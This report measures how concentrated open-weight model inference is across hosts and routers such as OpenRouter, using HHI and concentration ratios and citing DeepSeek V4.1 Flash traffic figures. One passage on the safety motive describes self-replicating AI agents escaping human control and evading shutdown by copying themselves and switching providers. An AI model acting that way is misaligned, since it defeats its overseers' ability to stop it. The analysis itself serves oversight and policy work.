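# How concentrated open-weight model inference is across hosts and routers

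## What hosts and routers do, and how concentration is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The larger open-weight models need specialised machines for inference, so many of their users buy the output from a company that has the machines. This company is called a host, or "inference provider" in much of the trade. First-party hosts serve models they made, and independent hosts serve other companies' models. Hosts charge by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and quote prices per million tokens.

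Customers send requests either directly to a host or through a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. According to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the leading router is OpenRouter. It gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models and chooses a host when several serve the same model. Direct traffic means requests that reach a host without passing through a public router. A listing is a host's published offer to serve a given model, whether or not anyone uses it.

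Although open weights can be copied freely, how hard it would be to close the market for running them depends on how many companies carry the traffic and what each of them can refuse.

### One request, step by step

A programmer's coding assistant might run on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assistant sends a router a request containing the programmer's question, the relevant files and the model's name. The assistant's settings can partly determine which host serves the request before it is sent. Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, a manual page for an agent program, gives sample settings under which requests for Kimi K2.6 go first to Moonshot's own service and then to Together AI, an independent host. The same settings allow only OpenAI to serve an OpenAI model.

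The router then picks a host, and OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes the default procedure. The router first drops hosts that cannot handle the request, such as those that do not support tool use when the request needs it. It favours hosts without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. Among the cheapest of these it picks one at random, with odds inversely proportional to the square of the price, and keeps the rest as fallbacks. In the manual's example, host A charges $1 per million tokens, host B $2 and host C $3, and B has just had outages. A is nine times as likely as C to get the request first. If A fails, the router tries C and then B.

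With B healthy again, the weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, which send about 73 percent of first attempts to A, 18 percent to B and 8 percent to C. A host that charges twice as much as its rival gets a quarter of the rival's traffic. Some of the concentration among hosts on OpenRouter therefore comes from OpenRouter's own rule, although customers can turn off the draw by specifying an order of hosts or sorting by price or speed.

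The chosen host runs the model on its processors, generates the answer token by token, counts the input and output tokens, and returns the text through the router to the assistant. OpenRouter earns its money from fees. Demirer and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, customers who bought credit from OpenRouter paid an extra 5.5 percent, and those who used their own account key from a host paid 5 percent of what the call would have cost.

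### Who can refuse

The developer of the assistant can turn a user away or exclude particular hosts. The router can turn away a customer, who then loses access to every host behind it at once. A host can refuse a request because its moderation filter flags the request, the customer has hit a rate limit, or the service is down.

A refusal by one host is the easiest to work around. By default, OpenRouter tries the next host when one fails, and a customer who has listed a substitute model gets that model after almost any error, including a moderation flag, so the programmer may never notice. But customers can restrict which hosts they use by requiring that hosts store no data, accepting only certain hosts, or setting a maximum price above which the request does not run. A customer with strict conditions therefore depends on fewer hosts than the listings suggest. If the router itself refuses,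 the customer has to open an account with another router or go to a host directly.

It is less clear how well a host could identify the customers it is meant to refuse. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that the identity checks and record-keeping that earlier work proposed for companies renting out machines for training could in principle apply to companies that serve inference. But training customers are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas inference involves many small requests, often written by programs. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the inference stage and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial production. Those fifteen are ready to use only where the company serving the model cooperates, so a host that chooses not to check its customers would weaken any scheme of refusals, even if its share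 is small.

The model's maker is not on this list of parties unless it also hosts the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who may serve them. Once a maker publishes the weights, it cannot control the copies on other people's machines, and any firm with enough processors can download them and sell inference, as Demirer and colleagues point out. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) considers this an advantage for governments, because no vendor's policy can withdraw the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that nobody can contain a dangerous model after its release. People who run models on their own machines still rely on a few sites to download them, which *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes as a new form of centralisation. A site could make a model harder for new users to find by deleting its copy,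 but existing copies would still work.

A user without suitable machines must buy inference, and a seller can refuse. The same is true of an AI agent that has escaped human control, which is the main safety reason for measuring concentration. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, examines OpenClaw, an open-source program whose agents each consist of roughly 50 kilobytes of text files and depend on a separate language model. Such an agent can copy itself to a new server far more easily than a model could copy its own weights, but every copy still needs inference. Server companies, model providers and payment services could each cut it off. According to the post, however, the agent can switch to any other model and provider, and shutting it down becomes very hard if it uses an open model on decentralised machines. A few companies can decide to cut an agent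 off from a closed model, but for an open-weight model it depends on how many hosts and routers would have to refuse together, and how much of everyone else's use would stop if they did.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest companies. CR4 covers the largest four, and CR10 the largest ten. The ratio closely fits the question of refusal because CR4 is the share of traffic that refusals by the four largest companies would interrupt until users found substitutes. However, it ignores how that share is split among the four.

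The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, takes that division into account. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all companies in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring gives large companies extra weight. With shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the largest company contributes more than half of that. The index approaches zero in a market of very many small companies and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly.

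An HHI is easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of companies, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. This formula comes from a market of N equal companies, where each has a share of 100/N percent and the HHI is therefore N × (100/N)² = 10,000/N. The market in the example has four companies and an HHI of 3,000, so it is as concentrated as a market with 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3, equal companies.

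| Shares (percent) | CR4 | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 100 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 100 | 3,400 | 2.9 |

The last row shows the first market after its two smallest companies merge. A merger of companies with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. If two hosts that look independent turn out to have the same owner, adding 2ab for their shares corrects the index.

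In practice the list of shares is seldom complete. Demirer and colleagues note, for example, that OpenRouter publishes the tokens each host carried for a given model only for the ten largest hosts. Missing small shares change the index little, because their squares are tiny. Suppose the known shares are 40, 30 and 10 percent, and the remaining 20 percent belongs to hosts of unknown size, none above 10. The known shares contribute 2,600, and the rest adds at most 20 × 10 = 200, or almost nothing if those hosts are very small. The index therefore lies between 2,600 and 2,800. It is much less certain when the unknown remainder might include a large company, as direct traffic might.

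The usual thresholds for concentration come from competition law. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the Merger Guidelines that the department and the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2023, classifies a US market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. If a merger adds more than 100 points in such a market, the agencies presume that it harms competition, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), an explainer that cites the guidelines, classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. An HHI of 1,000 corresponds to an effective number of 10 companies, and an HHI of 1,800 to about 5.6.

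Older, laxer thresholds are still in use. The 2010 guidelines set the upper threshold at 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and an earlier Department of Justice explainer started the moderate band at 1,500, so a label such as "moderately concentrated" needs a date. The change of administration in 2025 did not at first bring the old thresholds back. Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*, a law firm's note, reports that the new chairman of the Federal Trade Commission kept the 2023 guidelines in force. All of these thresholds exist to screen mergers, so they offer only a familiar scale for studying refusals of service.

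### Makers, hosts and routers are separate markets

A concentration figure for "the inference market" can describe the companies that make models, the hosts that run them, or the routers that pass requests along, and the three figures can be very different. If everyone used one open-weight model, served by ten hosts of equal size, and every request went through a single router, the HHI would be 10,000 among makers, 1,000 among hosts and 10,000 among routers. The maker would have no power to stop anyone from using the model, while the router would have a great deal, at least until customers opened accounts with the hosts.

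Company names can also be ambiguous. "DeepSeek's share" may mean the tokens DeepSeek's models produce on any host, or the tokens DeepSeek sells as a first-party host. For an open-weight model, the first figure can be far larger than the second.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices from March 2026, reports concentration figures that are easy to misread. Its subtitle refers to competition in "inference services". The HHI falls from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 3,215 a year later, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. The effective number rises from 2.2 to 4.8, and CR4 falls from about 95 percent to 81 percent. The fall in concentration reflects a drop in OpenAI's share from 65 percent to 34 percent and a rise in DeepSeek's from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

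The vendors in Du's price records are model makers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The records include both closed and open-weight models, and the figures do not show how many hosts serve any open-weight model. Du also had no data on volumes and estimated the shares from proxies, which is enough to show a broad trend but makes the individual values imprecise.

Du calls the market of 2025 and 2026 "moderately concentrated" because the index has dropped below 2,500, but that threshold comes from the older guidelines. Under the 2023 guidelines, the market is highly concentrated in every period Du reports, including 2026. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. The decline in the index gives that conclusion some support, but the classification does not.

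### Tokens, spending and requests

Even when the list contains the right companies, their shares depend on the unit of measurement. The three hosts in OpenRouter's manual illustrate how much, assuming that all three are healthy, every request is equally long, and the default draw chooses the host.

| Host | Price per million tokens | Share of requests and tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
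| A | $1 | 73% | 55% |
| B | $2 | 18% | 27% |
| C | $3 | 8% | 18% |
| HHI | | about 5,800 | about 4,050 |
| Effective number | | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The traffic is identical in both columns, but the market looks much less concentrated in dollars because the cheap host carries most of the tokens and earns little on each. Real price gaps are far wider than three to one. Du found models on OpenRouter priced from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens.

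Measuring by spending can also make open-weight inference look negligible when its volume is not, because open models are cheaper than closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal measured intelligence, and that they never held as much as 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. If average prices differed by the same factor, a 30 percent share of tokens would account for only about 4 percent of spending.

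Tokens also differ in price. Hosts usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and much less for cached tokens, which are text that a customer sends repeatedly and the host does not have to process again. Free offers add to token counts but not to spending. Two hosts with equal token counts can have very different revenues if one mainly handles long cached documents and the other generates long answers.

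A host's share of requests can differ from its share of tokens because requests vary in length. Suppose one host receives a coding job of 100,000 tokens while its rivals together receive nine chat messages of 1,000 tokens each. That host has 10 percent of the requests and 92 percent of the tokens. If it refused service, one task in ten would stop, but the other hosts would have to take on nearly all of the computing work, and they might not have enough spare machines.

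## How many hosts serve each open model

OpenRouter publishes a page for each model it carries, listing the hosts that serve it. Demirer and colleagues collected old copies of these pages from the Internet Archive, scraped new ones, and recorded each host's price, speed and data policy. They had seen 27 hosts by November 2024, and the total rose to 39 in February 2025, 48 in April and 90 in December. Most of the new hosts joined to serve open-weight models.

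The December figure of 90 is a running total, so it includes any hosts that had already closed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of OpenRouter's traffic published in the same month, puts the number of hosts at "more than 60". The early figures may be too low, because until April 2025 Demirer and colleagues could see the price of only one host per model, the one OpenRouter advertised, and may have missed others. The rise from 48 to 90 is therefore better evidence of growth than the rise from 27 to 48. By 26 August 2026 the list had grown to 103 hosts, including sellers of closed models such as OpenAI, according to Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which tracks traffic and prices on the router.

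The total number of hosts can grow without each model gaining more of them. In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 137 open models on OpenRouter with a single host and 32 with two. Only 14 had ten or more, though a few of those had over 20. Up to three-quarters of the open models therefore depended on one company. Most closed models also had one host, so these open models look little better off.

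But these counts weight every model equally, regardless of its traffic. Many single-host models are probably variants that no second company thought worth hosting. A sole host of an open-weight model is also in a weaker position than the maker of a closed one, because other companies can start serving the same weights. Finding out how many companies serve most of the traffic requires looking at the popular models.

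### The hosts of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters, so even at four bits per parameter its weights take up about 276 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. In the week to 7 December, its October update ranked first in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens, and the September original ranked second with 13 trillion.

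Four weeks after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the price-tracking site ModelIndex showed 31 listings for it (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). In the same week, the site showed 29 for the July version of the previous model (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026) and 19 for the April version (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). ModelIndex calls these listings "providers", but each one is an endpoint, an address at which a host serves a model on one set of terms. A host can have several endpoints. Baseten and CheaperInference each have two for V4.1 Flash, so its 31 listings come from at most 29 companies. The July version's listings come from at most 25 companies, and the April version's from at most 18.

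On 23 November, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) listed 29 companies offering the model through 37 endpoints. DeepSeek, which developed the model, was not among them. It had moved its own service from this September release to the October update.

Some of the 29 hosts, such as DeepInfra, Fireworks, Together AI and Parasail, specialise in running open models. CoreWeave, Crusoe and DigitalOcean also rent out machines. Google, Alibaba and Baidu are large technology companies with their own models, and Cohere and Reka are smaller model makers that now sell a rival's model. Most of the well-known hosts are American, but Alibaba, Baidu, SiliconFlow and StreamLake are Chinese and Cohere is Canadian, so an order from one government would not reach all of them.

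Their terms differ widely. The table gives eight of the October listings, with prices in dollars per million tokens for new input, cached input and output. The last column is calculated from those prices, as explained below.

| Host | Input | Cached | Output | Precision | Uptime | Cents per million tokens, agent mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | 0.018 | 0.010 | 1.00 | not stated | 100.0% | 2.4 |
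| Decart | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.18 | fp4 | 97.5% | 2.1 |
| DekaLLM | 0.120 | 0.005 | 2.40 | not stated | 98.6% | 4.0 |
| DeepInfra | 0.140 | 0.004 | 0.42 | fp8 | 100.0% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.60 | not stated | 100.0% | 1.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.65 | fp8 | 99.9% | 4.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.300 | 0.030 | 1.20 | not stated | 100.0% | 5.0 |
| Fireworks | 0.300 | 0.006 | 1.20 | not stated | 82.9% | 2.7 |

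Relace looks cheapest by a wide margin if one reads only the input price. Hardly anyone pays that price, however. Programs that work as agents send the same long history again at every step, so nearly all their tokens are cached input. Vantage estimates that 98.6 percent of the tokens DeepSeek handled for the October update on 27 November were input, and that 98.6 percent of that input came from the cache. For DeepSeek's October prices the cost of a million tokens in that mix is

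0.986 × (0.986 × $0.003 + 0.014 × $0.15) + 0.014 × $0.60 ≈ $0.013.

If every host achieved the same cache rate, DeepInfra and DeepSeek would be the cheapest of the eight and Relace would cost about twice as much. DeepInfra and DeepSeek also carry a large part of the traffic.

List prices can also change within days. The lowest input price for the April version fell from 3 cents per million tokens on 29 September to 0.02 cents on 1 October, then rose to 2.2 cents by 4 October.

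Precision is the number of bits a host uses to store each parameter. Converting a model from eight bits to four reduces the memory it needs and makes it cheaper to serve, but may make its answers worse. Of the first 26 listings for October in order of input price, twelve were labeled "fp8" (eight bits), two "fp4" and twelve had no label. The labels are hard to interpret for this model because DeepSeek released the weights in a mixture of four-bit and eight-bit precision, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models. The expert layers, blocks of which the model uses only a few for each token, have four bits per parameter, and nearly everything else has eight. A host that advertises fp4 may therefore be running the weights as DeepSeek released them.

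Uptime varied less, with most of the October listings above 97 percent and Fireworks the clear exception at 82.9 percent. By 23 November every endpoint in OpenRouter's standard rotation, including Fireworks, was at 98.5 percent or better. Having many hosts also lets OpenRouter reroute requests when one fails. It answered 99.85 percent of requests over the previous 24 hours, and estimates that it would have answered 98.29 percent without rerouting.

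No single list of hosts is complete. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a page from the router Opper, names six hosts that OpenRouter did not list on 23 November, including GreenPT and Lyceum. ModelIndex lists six more, including DeepSeek. Together, the three lists contain at least 41 companies that offered the September model at some point in the autumn. Anyone trying to cut off access by writing to the hosts on OpenRouter's page would have missed at least 12 others.

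### Other popular models

DeepSeek's Flash models have the most hosts in the figures below, which come from different counts and are only roughly comparable. For models marked "tested", the figure is the largest number of hosts that He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested on any one task in *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, so the true number of listings may be higher.

| Model | Maker | Hosts | Basis |
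|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 29 | OpenRouter, 23 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 20 | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | 13 | OpenRouter, 18 November 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 11 | tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 7 | tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 5 | tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 5 | tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 4 | tested |
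| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Mistral | 4 | tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 1 | OpenRouter, 17 October 2026 |

The count for V4 Pro comes from DeepInfra (2026), which also sells access to the model but was describing a competitor's page. The number of hosts seems to depend more on demand for a model and how new it is than on how well known its maker is. Llama 4 Maverick comes from one of the largest companies in the world and had four testable hosts. If all four stopped serving it, nobody could buy it through that router until another company hosted it. Small models like Llama 3.1 8B can also run without a host, on a good home computer.

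The single-host listing in the last row was temporary. DeepSeek released an updated snapshot of V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) showed DeepSeek as the only host, though the page already linked to the downloadable weights. Six weeks later, DeepInfra alone was processing more than two trillion tokens a day with the same snapshot. Some of the 137 single-host models in Demirer and colleagues' count may have been equally new, while others had one host because few people wanted them. In both cases, the sole host has little lasting power to keep the model from users.

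### How the DeepSeek traffic splits

The October snapshot matters most because it has by far the most traffic. It had 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28 percent fewer than the week before. The earlier week therefore had about 108 trillion tokens (77.8 / 0.72), an average of 15.4 trillion a day in late November.

Vantage estimates that on 27 November DeepSeek itself handled 6.14 trillion tokens of this snapshot, or 40 percent of an average day's total, and DeepInfra handled 2.27 trillion, or 15 percent. Other hosts handled the remaining 45 percent, about 7 trillion tokens. Wafer, the next-largest independent host on OpenRouter that day, handled 1.88 trillion tokens across all its models, so its share of the snapshot was at most 12 percent.

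The 40 percent is an upper estimate of DeepSeek's usual share for two reasons. First, the 27th was DeepSeek's busiest day on OpenRouter since at least July. On the three days before, it handled 2.5, 3.7 and 3.8 trillion tokens across all its models, between 16 and 25 percent of the snapshot's daily average. Second, the snapshot's total traffic may also have been above average on the 27th, which would lower DeepSeek's share for that day. A fair guess is that DeepSeek's share was a quarter on an ordinary day that week and two-fifths at the peak.

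At a 40 percent share, DeepSeek contributes about 1,600 points to the HHI. DeepInfra's 216 points bring the total to the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market before any other host is counted. At 25 percent, the two together contribute about 840. The same model could therefore fall on either side of the threshold within one week. All of these figures are based on Vantage's estimates. Vantage's token totals are consistent from page to page, but its dollar figures are not. It lists DeepSeek's billings on 27 November as $83,900 on one page and $974,500 on another.

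DeepSeek's share also fell after it released R1 in January 2025. Customers first used DeepSeek's own service, then spread out to other hosts. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that other hosts' traffic for R1 and its sister model V3 had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's launch, while DeepSeek's own service was losing share every month. For the October snapshot, DeepSeek's share fell from 100 percent on the first day to 40 percent or less in six weeks.

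OpenRouter publishes the split directly for the September version. On 1 December, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* listed 25 hosts, four fewer than the week before, and 34 endpoints. The four largest endpoints carried 13.2, 10.4, 9.4 and 9.2 percent of the tokens. Some companies own more than one endpoint, and the prices match those on the 23 November list closely enough to group the endpoints by owner. Wafer's two endpoints total 15.0 percent, DeepInfra's three 13.9 percent and Inference.net's two 10.8 percent. CR4 is therefore at least 49 percent and the HHI at least 850, which gives an effective number of no more than 12 companies. That is less than half the number of hosts listed, but the market is still unconcentrated by the 2023 guidelines.

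The April version, *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423*, is different. OpenRouter listed 13 hosts for it on 18 November, but one endpoint carried 38.5 percent of the tokens. That endpoint's price matches DeepInfra's, and two more endpoints at DeepInfra's prices for faster and slower service bring the company's share to 45.3 percent. The next three hosts had 11.4, 10.3 and 9.6 percent, so the four largest hosts' combined share (CR4) was 77 percent. The squared shares of all 13 hosts add up to about 2,500, equivalent to four hosts of equal size. If DeepInfra alone refused to serve this model, the other twelve would have to handle 83 percent more tokens to replace it.

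The number of hosts is a poor guide to concentration, even between two versions of the same model on the same router. The September version had about twice as many hosts as the April version but about three times the effective number of hosts.

### Why a listing is not the same as usable capacity

He and colleagues tested whether hosts of the same model offer equivalent service. They sent questions to six open-weight models through a public router, fixing the host for each request and turning off the fallback to other hosts. The three tasks were sorting text by sentiment, extracting facts and solving multi-step mathematics problems. Each of the 18 combinations of model and task had between 4 and 11 hosts. A host counted as good enough if its accuracy was within five percentage points of the best host for the same model and task. To be chosen, it also had to be available more than 90 percent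 of the time.

On easy work, every host sorted every text correctly, whatever it charged. Based on the published accuracy ranges, every host was within the five points in 11 of the 18 combinations. In five of the other seven, the cheapest host was among those outside the five points. The gaps were widest in mathematics, where the best host of Llama 3.3 70B solved 75 percent of the problems and the worst solved 40 percent.

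These first tests were short, and one wrong answer in fifteen lowers a score from 100 to 93 percent, so the smaller gaps could be chance. He and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with three standard benchmarks, using 100 to 150 questions for each host and task. Many hosts again proved equivalent. But one host of Llama 3.3 70B scored close to the others on general knowledge and far below them on multi-step reasoning, so a customer who tested it only with knowledge questions would have missed the difference.

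The number of usable hosts therefore depends on the task, and customers cannot identify them from the price or the precision label. Across the benchmarks, the median correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05, and between price and availability it was zero. The only advantage of more expensive hosts was speed. Two endpoints with the same precision label could also differ sharply in accuracy. This is a problem for customers whose router favours low prices, as OpenRouter does by default. When He and colleagues simulated a system that always chose the cheapest host, it sent more than half of the queries on two of the three benchmarks to endpoints below the quality floor.

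Speed narrows the choice further. The researchers checked twelve combinations and found that all had an adequate host that could answer within ten seconds. Only six had one that could answer within one second, and the cost was 2.6 times as high as without a time limit. Demirer and colleagues found a similar spread in response times across OpenRouter in 2025. In 14 percent of their observations, a host took more than five times as long to respond as the fastest host of the same model.

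The set of usable hosts also changes. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The cheapest host that was both accurate and available had changed in 4 of 17 combinations by the second round, and in 2 of 18 between the second and the third. These changes had little to do with price. They happened because hosts had left the market, started limiting customers' requests, recovered from outages or quietly become less accurate, none of which a count of listings would have shown.

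Legal conditions can rule out more hosts than quality requirements do. V4.1 Flash had 29 hosts, but OpenRouter's regional service did not offer the model in November, so a customer who had to keep data inside the European Union could not use any of them through that service. Opper had four hosts that met the condition. If those four refused to serve the customer, neither service would provide a host that did.

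Some listings may not represent separate machines, because a company can buy tokens from another host and sell them under its own name. Even one undetected reseller makes a list of hosts look more diverse than it is. Fireworks AI's *Inference Providers vs API Routers* points out that an intermediary can sometimes forward requests to a host's public endpoint without deep integration into the host's systems. It adds that most hosts have terms governing how others may use or resell their service, which suggests that some companies want to resell. ModelIndex labels CheaperInference, one of the companies with two listings, a marketplace, which suggests that it runs at least some requests on other firms' machines. OpenRouter asks applicants for a working endpoint, monthly invoices and a published privacy policy, all of which a reseller can supply. If a reseller's only supplier refuses service,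 both listings disappear.

Hosts often set strict caps on how much a customer can send, especially on free offers. DeepInfra's cheaper tier of V4.1 Flash, sold for work that can wait, appears on the same page as the ordinary endpoints. The tier's uptime was 55.5 percent on 23 November, and OpenRouter left it out of the standard rotation.

Some hosts list models but get little or no traffic. On 26 August, 21 of the 103 hosts on OpenRouter had no observed traffic. On 1 December, 13 of the 34 endpoints for the September version of V4.1 Flash each carried less than 1 percent of its traffic, for a total of 3.3 percent, and four of these rounded to zero. The public figures don't show whether an idle endpoint has a rack of free machines behind it or just enough to answer a test request. Spare machines would matter if the large hosts stopped serving a model.

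Some evidence suggests that an established host can expand quickly. On 31 July, the day DeepSeek released the July version of V4 Flash, DeepInfra handled 187 billion tokens on OpenRouter. Five days later it handled 780 billion, more than four times as many. Some of that growth may have been cached text, which takes little computing, so its computing load may not have quadrupled. DeepInfra was already one of the larger hosts. It is unknown whether small hosts could do the same, since few of them have ever had enough traffic to test this.

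## OpenRouter's traffic divided by host

OpenRouter gives the best public view of how much traffic each host carries across all the open-weight models it serves, because it publishes much of its usage data. When it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day, over 400 models, and more than 10 million developers and companies as users. It had 90 employees. Stripe agreed to pay $8 billion (Albergotti, 2026).

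OpenRouter's traffic has since grown to 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The weekly total was 29 times the 7.18 trillion recorded a year earlier.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and young software firms that want one account for many models. In September its home page featured the coding tools Replit and Kilo Code and an agent program called Hermes Agent. Aubakirova and Midha's *State of AI* study found that more than half of usage came from outside the United States and that Asia's share had risen from about 13 to 31 percent. These locations come from billing addresses, so they can be wrong for people who use a company account billed in another country.

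OpenRouter organises most of its public data by model. According to its manual, its data service provides daily token totals since January 2025 for the 50 most-used models and one combined total for all the others. Each total includes both the tokens customers sent and the tokens the model generated. Totals by subject, such as programming or law, are estimates from a sample. This dataset has no totals by host, but Vantage provides a daily token count for each host and an estimate of what the host billed.

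### The rise of open-weight models

Open-weight models were still a minority on OpenRouter when Aubakirova and Midha published their study in December 2025. With colleagues at OpenRouter, they analysed records of over 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records included the time, model, host and token counts of each request, but not its text. They inferred what people used the models for from an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25 percent of requests.

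Over that year, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0 percent of weekly tokens and other open-weight models 13.7 percent. Their combined share rose to about a third by late 2025. It jumped when strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out and stayed up in the following weeks, which suggests that customers were using the models regularly.

The study reports market shares by model maker, and the market is concentrated. DeepSeek's models produced 14.4 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens from the ten largest open-weight makers, or 43 percent. The HHI among those ten is about 2,370, the same as in a market of 4.2 equal-sized makers. But the market was becoming less concentrated. In late 2024 two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens, and a year later no single model had more than a quarter. Aubakirova and Midha thought the open-weight share had settled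 at roughly 30 percent.

Neither pattern lasted through 2026. The open-weight share rose from 26.8 percent to 71.7 percent in the year to November, according to *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026). The post announced a partnership between OpenRouter and Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. An AI-written news digest of the same title (SnipVote, 2026) gives both figures in its summary of the post.

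Two other counts help date the change. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) sorts the ten largest labs into open and closed and adds up their tokens from OpenRouter's daily data. Tunguz sorts individual models and leaves out traffic that OpenRouter does not attribute to a named model.

| Period | Open-weight share | Tokens counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
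| November 2024 to November 2025 (weekly average) | 26.7% | all | Aubakirova and Midha |
| November 2025 | 26.8% | all | Hanouti and colleagues |
| March 2026 | about 40% | ten largest labs | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
| Early June 2026 | 69.1% | named models | Tunguz |
| Mid-June 2026 | about 60% | ten largest labs | *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* |
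| November 2026 | 71.7% | all | Hanouti and colleagues |

The apparent dip in mid-June comes from differences in method. Most of the change happened between March and June, as tokens became much cheaper. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open-weight models passed half of OpenRouter's usage after March. Token volume nearly tripled in the same period, while OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 percent.

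Applying the two November shares to Yicai Global's weekly totals gives about 1.9 trillion open-weight tokens a week in 2025 and 151 trillion in 2026, roughly 80 times as many. Closed-model traffic also grew, from about 5.3 trillion to 59 trillion tokens a week, an elevenfold increase.

Much of OpenRouter's open-weight traffic now goes to DeepSeek's models. In the week to 22 November, Yicai Global counted 65 trillion tokens for the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 15.4 trillion for the September version. Together they had 38 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter and, on the same assumption, about 53 percent of the open-weight tokens. Excluding those two models, the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens would have been about 54 percent. DeepSeek therefore regained the position in 2026 that it had lost in 2025, at least as a maker of models.

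In dollars, open-weight models are probably still the smaller part of OpenRouter's business. SnipVote reports that they cost about a quarter as much as closed models on average. With 71.7 percent of the tokens at a quarter of the price, their share of spending would be

0.717 × 1 / (0.717 × 1 + 0.283 × 4) ≈ 39 percent.

### One day in August, host by host

Vantage's table for Wednesday, 26 August 2026 is the fullest public record of how OpenRouter's traffic divides among hosts. Of its 103 entries, 82 had observed use, totaling 18.44 trillion tokens. One of the 21 idle entries is named "FakeProvider" and is presumably left over from testing, so the true number of hosts is slightly below 103.

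The table includes hosts of both open-weight and closed models and does not break down any host's tokens by model, so an estimate for open-weight models has to leave out whole hosts.

The largest entry, "Stealth", had 4.00 trillion tokens. OpenRouter lists "Stealth" as the author for models whose makers have not identified themselves, such as Tinsel Alpha, which appeared in December. A maker can test an unreleased model this way. Nobody else can download the model while the test runs, so it does not count as open-weight even if its maker publishes the weights later.

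The hosts that mainly serve closed models come to another 4.02 trillion:

| Host left out | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Unnamed row, probably Google | 1,620 |
| OpenAI | 1,280 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | 259 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 252 |
| Google AI Studio | 193 |
| Anthropic | 176 |
| Azure | 137 |
| xAI | 100 |

The table's one unnamed host is probably Google's cloud service, which sells models through OpenRouter but is not listed elsewhere in the table. The only named Google entry is AI Studio, a separate service for developers. The unnamed host's estimated billings of $2.39 million come to $1.48 per million tokens, compared with an average of 53 cents for the hosts that remain after the exclusions. This higher price also suggests that it mainly sells closed models.

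The calculation is then

18.44 − 4.00 − 4.02 = 10.42 trillion tokens,

spread over 73 hosts. This is 72 percent of all tokens outside the Stealth entry. Tunguz got 69 percent in June by sorting models, and Hanouti and colleagues reported 72 percent in November. The close match suggests that sorting by host does not go far wrong in total, although it could still misjudge individual companies.

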